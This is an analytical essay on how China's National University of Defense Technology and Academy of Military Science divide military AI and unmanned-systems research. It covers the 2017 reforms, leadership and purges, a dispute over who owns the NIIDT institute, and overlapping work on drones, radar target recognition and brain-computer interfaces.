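# The National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science in Chinese military AI research

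## How the 2017 reforms changed the two institutions

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in the southern city of Changsha, and the Academy of Military Science (AMS), in Beijing, are two large research bodies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Both work on artificial intelligence and unmanned systems such as drones and robots. Before 2017, NUDT trained engineers and built computers, while AMS wrote about how to fight wars. A reorganization that year gave each a new mandate and moved a good deal of laboratory science into AMS. Outside analysts have since disagreed about the purpose of the new arrangement.

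The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. Most PLA schools answer to a single service, such as the army or navy, but NUDT and AMS report directly to the CMC.

### The two bodies before the reform

NUDT descends from a military engineering academy that the PLA opened in Harbin in 1953. Most of that academy moved south to Changsha in 1970, and it took its present name in 1978. According to NUDT's prospectus for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), it is the only military school in Project 985, the state's program for building elite universities. Abroad, it is best known for its supercomputers. Tianhe-1A ranked as the world's fastest in 2010, and Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 to 2016. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List,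 which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

AMS, founded in 1958, worked mainly on doctrine, the internal guidance on how forces are to fight, from small-unit tactics up to strategy. Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, describes the academy in China Brief's *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* (2019). Its scholars began with a military "science" built on Marxist theory and later turned to the lessons of foreign wars. They also drafted China's defense white papers and published a standard work, *Science of Military Strategy*. A 2002 count put the staff at about 500 researchers. The academy was not really a school, since its graduate students took their degrees elsewhere. It also did little work on new technology. Wuthnow notes that the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on what AI or robotics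 might mean for strategy.

### What "intelligentization" means

PLA writers divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization gave the force engines and armor, and informatization linked it with computers and data networks. The third stage, intelligentization (智能化), puts AI into weapons, command and operations. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, surveyed recent PLA commentary and found the term applied to sensing across land, sea and air, processing battlefield data, and crewed and uncrewed machines working together. Much of the interest is in speed, because a commander who can observe, decide and act faster than the enemy has an advantage. The commentators also insist on human control, and some warn that repeated errors by an automated adviser would destroy commanders' trust in it.

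The official goal of the 2017 reforms was to win "informatized local wars", meaning regional conflicts, above all over Taiwan, that joint forces fight with advanced technology. This wording belongs to the second stage, informatization. A PLA spokesman first named intelligentization among the priorities of the defense budget in March 2026, as Guo Yuandan (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator whom Guo interviewed, judged that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, while intelligentization had only just begun. The 2017 reorganization was therefore supposed to help the PLA absorb several technologies, including AI, and was not an AI program from the start.

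### The new academy

Xi restructured the PLA in two rounds. In the first, in late 2015 and 2016, he set up a joint command structure and created the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. The second, in 2017, reached the lower levels of the force and the schools, and the PLA cut its officer academies from 63 to 34. Sometime that year, a high-level CMC commission began drawing up principles for military research across the PLA, focusing mainly on AMS.

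Xi publicly marked the changes in July 2017 by handing new flags to the leaders of AMS, NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University. He gave each institution a mission, which for AMS included bringing military theory and technology closer together.

AMS was then reorganized within weeks. According to Wuthnow in China Brief, it took in six institutes from the PLA's former general departments, the headquarters staffs abolished in the first round of reforms. The institutes covered medicine, systems engineering, chemical defense, defense engineering, military law, and new defense technology. All six are usually called technical, though the term hardly fits the law institute. The institute for new defense technology, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT, 国防科技创新研究院), houses the academy's centers for AI and for unmanned systems. Analysts disagree about its origins.

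AMS merged its older theoretical departments into two units, the War Institute and the Military Political Work Institute. This gave it eight institutes in all, along with a graduate department, an evaluation center and a military science information center. AMS had been an academy of doctrine, but most of its institutes were now scientific and technical. The number of institutes is a poor guide to where the people and money went, but the academy clearly moved toward science and technology.

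AMS also recruited civilians. It hired 120 young researchers from science and technology programs in 2017 and opened a second round in mid-2018. By May 2018, according to the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, AMS had more than 3,300 research tasks under way and had recently recruited 20 academicians, members of China's top scientific academies. These figures are hard to interpret because the incoming institutes already had projects before the merger, and those may make up a large part of the task total.

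### A lower grade, and the comparison with NUDT

While AMS was gaining institutes it lost a step in the PLA's hierarchy. The PLA gives every organization one of 15 grades, from platoon leader up to CMC vice chairman, and officers hold grades too. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, explains in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026) that an officer's grade matters more than his rank, and usually matches the level of the unit he leads. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

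Before the reform, AMS held the grade of military region leader, the same grade as the navy and the air force, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Assessing the PLA’s Promotion Ladder to CMC Member Based on Grades vs. Ranks*. Theater commands replaced the military regions in 2016, and the equivalent grade became theater command leader. Wuthnow reports that AMS then dropped one level, to theater command deputy leader, as did the National Defense University.

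NUDT ranks one grade below AMS, on the evidence of two sources written four years apart. A table of PLA schools in China Brief's *PLA Officer Cadet Recruitment* (2023) lists NUDT at corps leader grade and the National Defense University at theater command deputy leader grade. The table omits AMS because it is not a school, so its grade comes from the other source. AMS and NUDT both report to the CMC, so AMS is senior to NUDT but does not command it.

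In December 2019 Xi promoted seven officers to full general, the highest rank for officers in active service. Xinhua's *7 Chinese military officers promoted to rank of general* (2019) lists four leaders of theater commands, the commanders of the Rocket Force and the Strategic Support Force, and the head of AMS. His inclusion is surprising if AMS really stood a grade below the others' organizations. Perhaps he personally kept the higher grade, or perhaps the demotion mattered less in practice than on paper; Wuthnow himself writes that AMS had "technically" come down a level. The National Defense University still had the lower grade in 2023, which suggests that the demotion was real and lasted.

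### The enlarged university

NUDT also grew in 2017, but it absorbed five military colleges rather than laboratories. The colleges specialized in international relations, defense information, communications, electronic engineering, and meteorology and oceanography. The mergers let NUDT train a wider range of the specialists that joint operations need, such as linguists, forecasters and signals officers, but they had little to do with AI.

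The reorganized university had eleven colleges. Several carried on its old strengths, including those for computer science, systems engineering, aerospace and electronic science. The College of Intelligence Science and Technology is the most relevant to military AI. The "intelligence" in its name is 智能, the same word as in "intelligentization", and does not refer to spying.

Teaching remains a large part of NUDT's work. In 2023 it took in 2,532 cadets straight from high school, about one in six of all such cadets in the PLA, according to the China Brief article on recruitment. It was the only military school to recruit from all 31 of the mainland's regions.

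### Two presidents who moved to Beijing

The CMC chose Yang Xuejun, the president of NUDT since 2011, to run the new AMS. Yang is a computer scientist who became chief designer of the Yinhe-3 supercomputer in 1994, aged 31, and later of Tianhe-1. Wuthnow saw the appointment of an engineer to head the institution responsible for PLA doctrine as a symbol of the academy's new focus, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Xi made Yang a general in December 2019, while Yang was head of the AMS.

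Yang's successor in Changsha was Deng Xiaogang, who works on computational fluid dynamics (the simulation of air and water flows) and had directed a state laboratory for aerodynamics. Deng left the presidency of NUDT in December 2019, and Li Xiang replaced him. According to biographical listings, Deng then became a vice president of AMS. The evidence for his move is thinner than for Yang's, which Wuthnow and Xinhua together document well. If the listings are right, two presidents of NUDT in a row joined the leadership of AMS. Yang was the stronger link between the two bodies, because he took both his graduate degrees at NUDT and spent his career there, while Deng had trained elsewhere and stayed less than two and a half years.

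### Changes up to late 2026

A later reorganization partly reversed the 2017 consolidation by removing a college from NUDT. In 2024 the PLA replaced the Strategic Support Force with separate forces for aerospace, cyberspace and information support, which led to changes in its schools. On May 15, 2025, the defense ministry announced three new military academies, according to Chinascope's *China Establishes Three New Military Academies to Cultivate Specialized Talent* (2025). One of them, the Information Support Forces Engineering University in Wuhan, took over NUDT's Information and Communications College and merged it with an army school for communications sergeants. The announcement did not affect NUDT's main college for AI, the College of Intelligence Science and Technology.

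The CMC, which sits above both institutions and gives AMS its assignments, has lost most of its members. It had seven in 2022. On August 28, 2026, China formally removed the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the commission's state counterpart, leaving two active members, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Wuthnow, writing in the CSIS collection after the two generals came under investigation in January, judged that the CMC had already stopped functioning as an effective decision-making body.

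The current leaders of AMS and NUDT are hard to confirm because public listings can be out of date. Listings still name Yang as president of AMS, Ling Huanxin as its political commissar (the Party's officer, who shares the leadership) since June 2023, and Li Xiang as president of NUDT. At least one still names Deng as head of NUDT in another part of the same entry.

The scale of the purges is a further reason for doubt. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 47 officers who were generals in 2022 or became generals later. Yang, a general since 2019, is in this group. By February 2026 Xi had purged or potentially purged 41 of the 47, with "potentially" covering officers who missed meetings they should have attended. Lin and colleagues name three generals outside the CMC whom Xi could promote to it at once. Yang is not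 among them, but this proves little because a scientist of 63 would be an unlikely choice anyway. Lin and colleagues list military academies among the parts of the PLA that the purges have reached, but discuss no removal at AMS or NUDT.

According to Fravel, at least one holder of every position at theater command leader grade has been dismissed or has disappeared since 2022, compared with about 38 percent of positions one grade lower. The top posts at AMS therefore look much safer if the academy's grade was in fact lowered.

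Defense scientists have not been spared either. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three members from its roster, specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance, and the profile of the J-20 fighter's chief designer disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences website. Morris and colleagues, who report these cases, do not connect any of the four to AMS or NUDT. Yang, Ling and Li are therefore the last known leaders of the two institutions, but it would be rash to assume that any of them was still in office at the end of 2026.

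## Whether the two institutions were given different jobs

On paper, the reform separated teaching from research. After the mergers, the defense ministry counted 43 military schools plus the Academy of Military Science, as Zhao (2017) reported in *Keep eye to future, Xi urges*. NUDT was one of the 43. At the flag ceremony on July 19, 2017, Xi described the reorganization as a way to build one system for training military personnel and another for military research, according to an extract from 学习强国 (Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app). But he also called both schools and research bodies the backbone of the effort to strengthen the PLA through science. NUDT had been building supercomputers for decades by then, and none of his known remarks that day suggested it should stop.

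### What Xi told each body in 2017

Zhao's article in the state-run China Daily gives the simplest version of the instructions. Xi asked AMS to strengthen innovation across organizations and disciplines. He ordered NUDT, together with the National Defense University, to produce more commanders and specialists for modern joint operations. On its own, the article suggests that NUDT's job was to supply people.

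State television's lead item gave a fuller account. *CHINA-PLA*, from the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy (CCAS), an Indian research group, summarizes it in English. In this version, Xi also urged NUDT to follow world trends in military science, work harder on breakthroughs in key technologies, and become a world-class institution of higher education. He wanted AMS to become a world-class research institution, called it the leading force of scientific research in the military, and told it to bring theory and technology closer together. The two goals are clearly different, but both require work on technology.

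A secondhand translation of a broadcast is weak support for any exact wording, but NUDT's later statements agree with it. NUDT's *At A Glance*, written in the university's 71st year, gives equal weight to training people and achieving breakthroughs in core technologies. Xi's letter for the 70th anniversary in 2023, as China Daily reported it, likewise paired independent innovation with training personnel. On July 19, 2025, eight years to the day after the ceremony, the university released a song for its graduates. The accompanying post, NUDT's *岁月如歌(40)| 《烽火》相传·砺剑新程* (2025), cites Xi's instruction, repeats the goal of a world-class institution of higher education, and lists an "unmanned vanguard" (无人先锋) among the song's themes. Although a graduation song is an unusual source, it is good evidence that the 2017 mandate was still in use and that the university now connects it with AI and drones.

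### The academy's three duties

Xi gave AMS more detailed orders when he inspected it on May 16, 2018. He called for innovation in three areas, which Xinhua's *Xi demands high-level research institutions for strong military* (2018) translates as military research, defense technology and the way the military organizes research. Zhang's *President calls for stronger military science studies* (2018) translates the first as "doctrine", which is more accurate judging by the academy's own term, 军事理论 (military theory). Xi wanted AMS scholars to develop a theory of warfare that suited China's own forces and carried Marxist military thought forward. He wanted its scientists to focus on what a war would require, and he again asked the academy to combine theory and technology. Zhang also reports that Xi told the academy to manage its research money better and to be more open and collaborative.

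An unsigned profile that Peking University hosts, *军事科学院简介* (2021), lists the three areas as the academy's duties, in the same order. It describes AMS as the highest institution for military science in the armed forces and as an adviser to the Party leadership and the CMC on military and technological questions. NUDT's account of itself mentions neither doctrine nor advising the leadership. Those two tasks, and finding better ways to organize research, set AMS apart from NUDT, while Xi assigned defense technology to both.

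The two bodies' figures for their size are hard to compare because they cover different things. In its profile, AMS claims 25 academicians, three large national science facilities, six state key laboratories (the government's label for laboratories it considers the country's best) and more than 200 military, provincial or ministerial key laboratories. NUDT had ten key laboratories in 2019, counting state and defense laboratories together, according to Wang Wowen, Ke Mingjun and Chen Xi (2019), in *“人才航母”奋进强军航程*, an article in PLA Daily. According to the same article, NUDT had a fifth of the PLA's new officers in training and a sixth of the military's doctoral students, and had won 36 national science prizes since 2013. NUDT is therefore both an unusually large school and a large research organization, however the ministry classifies it.

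AMS has a longer list of prizes, about 150 at the national level, but it gives no dates. Most of them must belong to the institutes that joined in 2017, since the old academy did little technical work. According to the profile, AMS is at or near the top in China in life sciences, big data, new energy and special materials. It does not mention AI or unmanned systems. The profile is a page of general praise, so the omission may not mean much, but the academy evidently did not put these two fields first when presenting itself to a university audience in 2021.

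### An incubator of technology, or a bridge to doctrine

Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, puts the most weight on the academy's technical role. In *Minds at War* (2020), she writes that AMS is now officially designated to lead the PLA's whole scientific enterprise. She points to NIIDT, whose work extends beyond AI and unmanned systems to fields such as biotechnology and quantum technology, and to the academy's leadership. Its leaders included Yang Xuejun, the supercomputer designer, and a vice president, He Fuchu, who had run the PLA's medical research academy and argued that biotechnology would be a commanding height of future military competition. In an earlier essay, quoted by Joel Wuthnow in China Brief, she suggested that AMS could become an "incubator" of technology for the PLA.

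This reading stays close to the official language. Xi had spoken of "incubating" groundbreaking technologies, in Zhang's English translation, less than two weeks before Kania's essay appeared, so her account of what the leadership wanted from AMS is well founded. It is less clear how much authority AMS has as a "leading force". The English phrase could mean the organization that does the best work or the one that directs everybody else's. AMS outranks NUDT but does not command it, and Kania gives no case in which AMS told NUDT what to study. The weaker sense, that AMS is the PLA's foremost research body, fits the record better.

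Wuthnow accepts that AMS might become an incubator, but he doubts that this was the main point of the merger. He argues that the institutes AMS absorbed already had innovative projects, which would have continued under any parent organization. The academy could also have recruited civilian scientists without a merger, since other parts of the PLA, including the National Defense University, already had ways to employ them. In his view, if the merger added anything, it was a link between new technology and doctrine, which the institutes could not provide before they joined AMS. The people who wrote the PLA's regulations had had little contact with its scientists and even less with civilian experts, so they were badly placed to judge how AI or robotics would affect a campaign.

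The idea predates 2017. Wuthnow cites a 2014 essay in which the AMS scholar Zhao Xiaozhuo praised Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for drawing the military concept of a "center of gravity" from Newton's physics. Zhao Xiaozhuo also admired the US military for building technology into its doctrine, a job done mainly by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. In July 2018 another AMS scholar argued in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, for a "deep integration" of theoretical and technical research, with more quantitative analysis in the theoretical work.

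PLA writers call this theory-technology integration (理技融合). Kania's 2019 slides, *Learning without Fighting*, define it as a way of using strategic and technical expertise together, so she and Wuthnow are describing the same policy, but they would measure its success differently. If AMS engineers built a better autonomous drone, the academy would have done its job as an incubator by Kania's standard. Wuthnow's standard would also require the drone to change what the academy's theorists write about how to fight, since the old institutes could have built the drone too.

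The choice of AMS is a good reason to accept Wuthnow's view of the merger's purpose. If the CMC had simply wanted stronger laboratories, the obvious home for at least the more technical institutes was NUDT, which already reported to the CMC and had the engineers, graduate students and computers. AMS had the people who wrote doctrine. Another possible explanation is that the CMC had abolished the general departments and their institutes needed to go somewhere. That may well account for the timing, and perhaps for the inclusion of an institute of military law, but it does not explain why the institutes went to an academy of theorists.

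His counterfactual has two weaknesses. A new parent can enlarge, redirect or close a project it inherits. The argument also assumes that each institute had a predecessor with work in progress, but analysts disagree about whether NIIDT, the one that matters most for AI, did. Wuthnow lists it among the institutes that AMS took over, while Kania writes that AMS launched it. If Kania is right, at least some of the academy's AI work may exist because of the reform.

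### Whether the theorists and engineers work together

Wuthnow's contacts at AMS suggested that, by January 2019, putting the two groups into one organization had mostly not made them cooperate. Scholars still worked largely in their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and had made little progress toward a more collaborative culture. Wuthnow found few examples of institutes working with each other. His contacts are anonymous, and he does not say how many there were. But they were admitting to a failure in something Xi had asked for, which makes their account more believable than the praise in the military press. Xi's call for more collaboration, ten months after the flag ceremony, also suggests that he was not yet satisfied.

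The achievements that Chinese media did publicize in 2018 fit this picture. AMS researchers had developed a diesel fuel made from coal for the PLA's ground equipment, which has no obvious bearing on doctrine. The War Institute, home of the academy's traditional theorists, had set up a laboratory for joint operations, and within months it had new models for simulating campaigns in computerized war games. This did bring technology to the people who study how to fight, but it happened inside a single institute, and Wuthnow does not report that any of the newly arrived engineers took part.

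Kania's evidence, from 2019 and early 2020, concerns AMS's ties with outside institutions. Her example of theory-technology integration is a closer partnership between AMS and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. AMS had also agreed to work with Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing", according to Wuthnow, and had a joint laboratory at Tianjin University for combining human and machine intelligence, according to Kania. These ties serve military-civil fusion, the national policy of sharing research between the armed forces and the civilian economy. They support the idea of AMS as an incubator but give little support to Wuthnow's idea, because an academy can work closely with outside scientists even if its own theorists and engineers don't work together.

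Wuthnow proposed three signs by which outsiders could judge whether this was changing:

- AMS moves its institutes closer together.
- Chinese media single out examples of joint work for praise.
- Experts from different institutes publish papers together.

These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. A shared campus makes cooperation easier, but institutes on the same campus may still work separately. Praise in the press is the weakest evidence, because Xi has publicly asked for integration and military newspapers therefore have a strong incentive to report it. Co-authorship is the best, because papers normally list each author's institute and joint papers can be counted. It still matters which institutes are listed. A paper by someone from the War Institute and someone from NIIDT would be more informative than one by chemists and doctors, which would cross an internal boundary without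 involving doctrine.

Published papers can also prove only so much, because the real product of theory-technology integration would be new regulations on how the PLA fights, and Wuthnow thought the next generation of these would most likely be classified. Kania's slides mention continued difficulty in turning theory into operational regulations that units could use, so in 2019 both analysts saw a gap between ideas about future war and working doctrine. Neither account goes beyond January 2020, so neither shows whether the three signs had appeared by 2026. AMS has had more than six years since those accounts ended to move its institutes and change its habits, and the picture of scholars keeping to their own communities should be read as a description of its first eighteen months.

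### Who decides what they work on

The division of labor between the two institutions depends partly on bodies within the CMC, two of which Kania describes. The CMC Steering Committee on Military Scientific Research sets priorities and strategic directions for research across the PLA. It is probably the commission that Wuthnow says drew up the principles for reforming military research in 2017. The CMC Science and Technology Commission is closer to the research. It guides technological innovation, promotes military-civil fusion, and oversees plans, programs and expert groups of senior scientists.

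Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, writes that the Science and Technology Commission wanted to be a "DARPA with Chinese characteristics". DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, picks problems and pays other organizations to work on them rather than running its own laboratories. By 2020 the Chinese commission had similar tools: a fund for cutting-edge technologies, a biology program that covered brain science and human enhancement, and a "rapid response small group" that looked for useful commercial technology. Its director at the time, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, expected AI to bring about a revolution in military affairs and thought the highest form of future intelligence would combine human and machine.

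The commission also paid for research at Tsinghua University, a civilian institution in Beijing, on how people and machines can work together. Separately, the CMC's Equipment Development Department supported several projects on quantum radar and sensing through a fund for defense key laboratories, a type of laboratory that NUDT also has.

This arrangement makes it hard to see AMS as the manager of Chinese military research. In Kania's own account, the steering committee chose the directions and the Science and Technology Commission ran the programs. AMS could advise on both, and its advice was presumably influential, but this did not give it the power to allocate money. NUDT, which was less senior and had more students, was in much the same position.

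It also helps to explain why the overlap in technology could last. A funding body that wants progress on a problem has no particular reason to care whether the researchers belong to a school or an academy, and it may even prefer two teams. None of these sources shows that the CMC planned the overlap for that purpose, but the 2017 instructions left it in place, and none of the bodies Kania describes had the job of removing it. This account describes the system between 2018 and 2020. Since the purges of the CMC, the bodies under it may no longer make decisions in the same way.

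## Who owns the defense technology institute and its unmanned-systems center

Much of what analysts write about AI at AMS concerns one part of it, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT). NIIDT's centers for AI and for unmanned systems are the main reason to consider AMS a technical rival to NUDT. Yet an early and detailed description of the two centers places them under NUDT. If that description is right, AMS has far less AI research of its own, and the 2017 merger of theorists and engineers left out some of the engineers who matter most for AI.

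### The institute and its centers

The institute's Chinese name, 国防科技创新研究院, means roughly "research institute for innovation in defense science and technology". It has no standard English translation. Joel Wuthnow calls the institute the "National Defense S&T Innovation Institute" in China Brief, and its researchers often list their affiliation on papers as the "Defense Innovation Institute". A search under one name can miss work published under another.

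NIIDT has centers for unmanned systems, AI and cross-disciplinary frontier technology (前沿交叉技术). Many of the public details about the first two come from *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a 2019 report by the American AI policy analyst Gregory Allen, published by Elsa Kania's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). According to Allen, both centers began work in Beijing in early 2018. Yan Ye led the Unmanned Systems Research Center (USRC) and Dai Huadong led the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC). By February 2019 each had more than 100 researchers.

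Of the two centers, Allen describes research only at the AIRC. Its staff did basic work on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. They applied machine learning to robotics, wireless communications, cybersecurity and the networks that connect machines in a swarm. Allen thought the center probably also did classified work, but he gives no example. Robotics and swarms would also fit the USRC, so the boundary between the two centers is unclear.

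Kania, also writing in 2019, put the number of researchers at several hundred. That is compatible with Allen's figure, which comes to more than 200 for the two centers together, especially since he reported that both centers were growing rapidly. The two analysts may also have counted different things, since Allen does not mention the third center.

Allen considered this one of the largest government AI research organizations in the world. Some companies had larger ones. He estimated that SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision firm, had about 600 full-time researchers and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had about 700 staff. The comparison probably overstates NIIDT's AI workforce, because building drones and robots involves much engineering that is not AI. But 200 was a large number for AMS, given how few researchers the old academy had employed. Allen also warned against estimating the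 AIRC's budget from its headcount, because AI specialists with Chinese doctorates generally earned much less than those trained in the West.

### Allen's case for NUDT

Allen calls NIIDT "an NUDT subsidiary" in passing and cites no source, but he was better placed than most foreign analysts to know. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met leaders of the military's AI research organizations, foreign ministry officials and company executives. Some of them spoke on condition of anonymity, so he may have had a well-informed source he could not name. AMS was among the hosts who invited him to the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that October. He also thanked Kania, among others, for comments on the report.

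His notes add that Dai was also a professor at NUDT's College of Computer Science. This is the only concrete link between the centers and NUDT that CNAS published, and it does not settle the question of ownership. Dai could have held the professorship as the head of an NUDT laboratory, or he could have moved to AMS and kept his old title. Such a move is plausible because Yang Xuejun, also a computer scientist, had gone from the university to the academy only months before the centers opened.

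Allen's statement in the same passage that the Ministry of National Defense established the two centers is also doubtful. The ministry mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and the public, and neither AMS nor NUDT answers to it. Foreign writers often use the ministry's name loosely for the PLA's leadership, so the slip is minor, but it suggests that Allen was more interested in what the centers did than in who commanded them.

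The names also make it easy to mistake the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology for a branch of the National University of Defense Technology. In Chinese, both names begin with the same four characters, 国防科技 (defense science and technology).

### The case for AMS

Wuthnow's article in China Brief, published only weeks before Allen's report, lists NIIDT among the institutes that joined AMS in 2017. It includes the institute's Chinese name, so the identification is clear. If NIIDT was part of AMS in 2017, the centers it opened in early 2018 belonged to AMS from the start. Wuthnow and Allen can both be right only if the whole institute moved to NUDT within about a year and a half of joining AMS, and neither mentions such a move.

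Kania also places NIIDT in AMS, as does a May 2025 report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body. The three accounts are not fully independent, since Wuthnow cites an earlier essay by Kania on the academy, and the 2025 report could have drawn on both. But Kania had commented on Allen's report, so she presumably knew his version when she placed NIIDT in AMS in 2020.

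The academy's 2021 profile does not name NIIDT, but it lists 国防科技创新 (innovation in defense science and technology) as one of the academy's three duties. The institute's name is that phrase followed by "research institute". Because the phrase is common in Chinese military writing, the match is at most weak evidence that the institute belongs to the academy.

The Academy of Military Science's graduate recruitment notice, *军事科学院2025年选拔招录硕士和博士研究生的通知* (2024), is slightly more relevant. It lists AI and frontier cross-disciplinary technology among the academy's main new fields, and these correspond to two of NIIDT's three centers. But it does not name the institute either. The recruiting team works on systems for testing AI, tracing the origin of computer code and finding software vulnerabilities, and it could belong to another part of AMS. The notice is good evidence that the academy does AI research,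 but it does not bear directly on the USRC because it does not list unmanned systems among the fields.

The addresses researchers list on their papers are more direct evidence of who owns the institute. Papers from the institute commonly list AMS as its parent body, although some list only NIIDT and Beijing. Authors normally know who employs them, and a published address is harder to misunderstand than a conversation at a conference. An address can mislead when someone holds two posts, as Dai apparently did, but holding two posts would not explain why authors place the institute itself under AMS.

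The evidence therefore fairly clearly favors AMS. Allen himself puts the USRC and the AIRC inside NIIDT, so both centers belong to AMS if the institute does. Both are also in Beijing, where AMS has its headquarters, but this adds little because NUDT could run laboratories there even though it is based in Changsha.

Later writing that calls NIIDT part of NUDT supports Allen's account only if it draws on its own Chinese source. A text that repeats the two directors he names, his opening date and his figure of over 100 researchers for each center is almost certainly based on his work, and such texts add no independent evidence, however many there are.

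Allen may have been partly right about where the staff came from. The academy's first round of civilian hiring brought in only 120 people for all of its institutes, so the two new centers are unlikely to have reached a combined staff of more than 200 by early 2019 mainly by recruiting civilians. Many of the researchers probably transferred from elsewhere in the PLA. NUDT is an obvious candidate, since it had the computer scientists and had just supplied the academy's president. If many did come from NUDT, a visitor who asked the staff about their backgrounds could easily have concluded that the centers belonged to the university. This is a guess, but it would explain how Allen, a careful observer with good access, made the mistake.

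### An old institute or a new one

The analysts who place NIIDT in AMS disagree about its origins. Wuthnow writes that all six institutes had belonged to the PLA's former general departments. Kania writes that AMS launched NIIDT. The China Aerospace Studies Institute writes that NIIDT was probably founded in the mid-2010s.

Wuthnow's account limits when NIIDT could have been founded. If it belonged to one of the general departments, it or a predecessor must have existed by the time they were dissolved, around the start of 2016. A founding date in 2014 or 2015 would fit. An institute founded later in 2016 would also count as "mid-2010s", but it would have needed a different parent.

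He also makes his claim about the six institutes as a group. It is easy to accept for military medicine, where the PLA had a research academy long before 2017, but he names no predecessor or particular department for NIIDT. The claim could be accurate for the other five institutes and less accurate for NIIDT, especially since NIIDT's name sounds as though it was chosen for the new mission.

The timing is a problem for Kania's version. AMS announced its new structure within weeks of the flag ceremony in July 2017, too soon to have built a research institute from nothing. The size of the two centers a year later also suggests that they drew on an existing pool of scientists. "Launched" could still be a fair description if AMS gathered people or small units from around the PLA into a new organization.

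NIIDT seems most likely to have been created in 2017 as a new institute, at least in name and structure, with staff and perhaps whole units that the PLA already had. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese document naming NIIDT before 2017 would be enough to reject this view in favor of Wuthnow's.

Allen dates both centers to early 2018, which would make them younger than the merger, whatever the institute's age. His error about ownership is not a strong reason to doubt this date. The head of a center would know and mention when it opened, while a foreigner could more easily misunderstand its place in the military hierarchy.

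Wuthnow's argument that the institutes' projects would have continued under any parent organization therefore does not apply to the centers, though their researchers may have brought unfinished work with them. The decision to staff each center with more than 100 people came after the reform, and Kania's description of NIIDT as new fits the centers well.

### The centers in 2025 and 2026

The information about Yan, Dai and staff numbers dates from early 2019 and may no longer be current. Later evidence covers the institute and the academy more than the individual centers. The China Aerospace Studies Institute still described NIIDT as part of AMS in May 2025, so NIIDT apparently survived the 2024 reorganization.

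AMS was also still looking for AI researchers. In its notice, it sought graduates in AI, computer science, integrated circuits and related subjects to begin in 2025. Applicants had to come from leading universities and research institutions, and those accepted would join the military. Applicants who failed the military's medical or political checks could still enter as civilian students if they met the academy's other requirements. These terms suggest that AMS was willing to relax its military entry standards for technical talent, though the places were not necessarily at NIIDT.

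It is reasonable to assume that NIIDT and its centers still existed at the end of 2026, since the known reorganizations of 2024 and 2025 concerned the PLA's forces and schools rather than AMS. It is less safe to assume that the USRC and the AIRC kept their names or still divided their work as Allen described.

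## Where their AI and unmanned-systems research overlaps

Because NIIDT is part of AMS, NUDT and AMS each have their own specialists in drones and AI. Their published work overlaps most clearly on unmanned vehicles and on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person operate a machine through recorded brain signals. There is less evidence on language models, and most of the discussion concerns a single paper.

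### Drones and machine vision

NUDT does much of its research on drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), in the College of Intelligence Science and Technology. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2025 report profiles the college, an unmanned-systems institute and a UAV team. One of the college's main interests is swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves so that nobody has to steer each one.

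By about 2019 Shen Lincheng, Wang Xiangke and their colleagues at the college had flown some 20 small fixed-wing drones in formation. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop and wait for the others as a quadcopter can, so it has to correct its position while moving. The team divided the swarm into groups. The group leaders coordinated with each other along set paths, and each of the other drones followed its group's leader, so no drone had to track the whole swarm. The flights showed that the method works for formation flying, which is much easier than carrying out a mission under enemy radio jamming.

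The obvious counterpart at AMS is NIIDT's Unmanned Systems Research Center, but Gregory Allen's 2019 account includes little about what it studied. AMS also backs a center in Tianjin, separate from its joint laboratory at Tianjin University, that works on coordinating unmanned vehicles. Researchers at the Tianjin center often list both it and NIIDT on their papers, so a count of papers by address can easily include the same work twice.

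Both institutions are interested in coordinating unmanned systems, but this covers a broad range of problems. Keeping aircraft in formation, for example, requires different methods from dividing a search among air and ground vehicles. Public descriptions of their research are too general to show whether they are working on the same problems.

The two bodies have worked on opposite sides of one problem in machine vision. NUDT has long had a laboratory for automatic target recognition, software that picks out objects of interest in images and radar data. In 2025 its researchers published SARATR-X, a general model for recognizing objects in radar images. Labeled radar images are scarce, so they first trained the model on unlabeled images and then adapted it with fewer labeled ones.

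NIIDT researchers, including Yao Wen and Jiang Tingsong, have published with Tang Guijian of NUDT's aerospace college on how a physical change to an object, such as a printed pattern, can make a vision system miss or misidentify it. In this case the two institutions were cooperating rather than repeating each other's work, but a few joint papers are weak evidence of how common such cooperation is.

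### Brain-computer interfaces

Hu Dewen is NUDT's best-known researcher on brain-computer interfaces. In the 2010s his group worked on spellers, which let a person type without moving. Letters flash on a screen, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response, and software works out which letter the person is looking at. Yin Erwei, then in Hu's group, helped design spellers that combined two kinds of brain response and were faster than those using only one.

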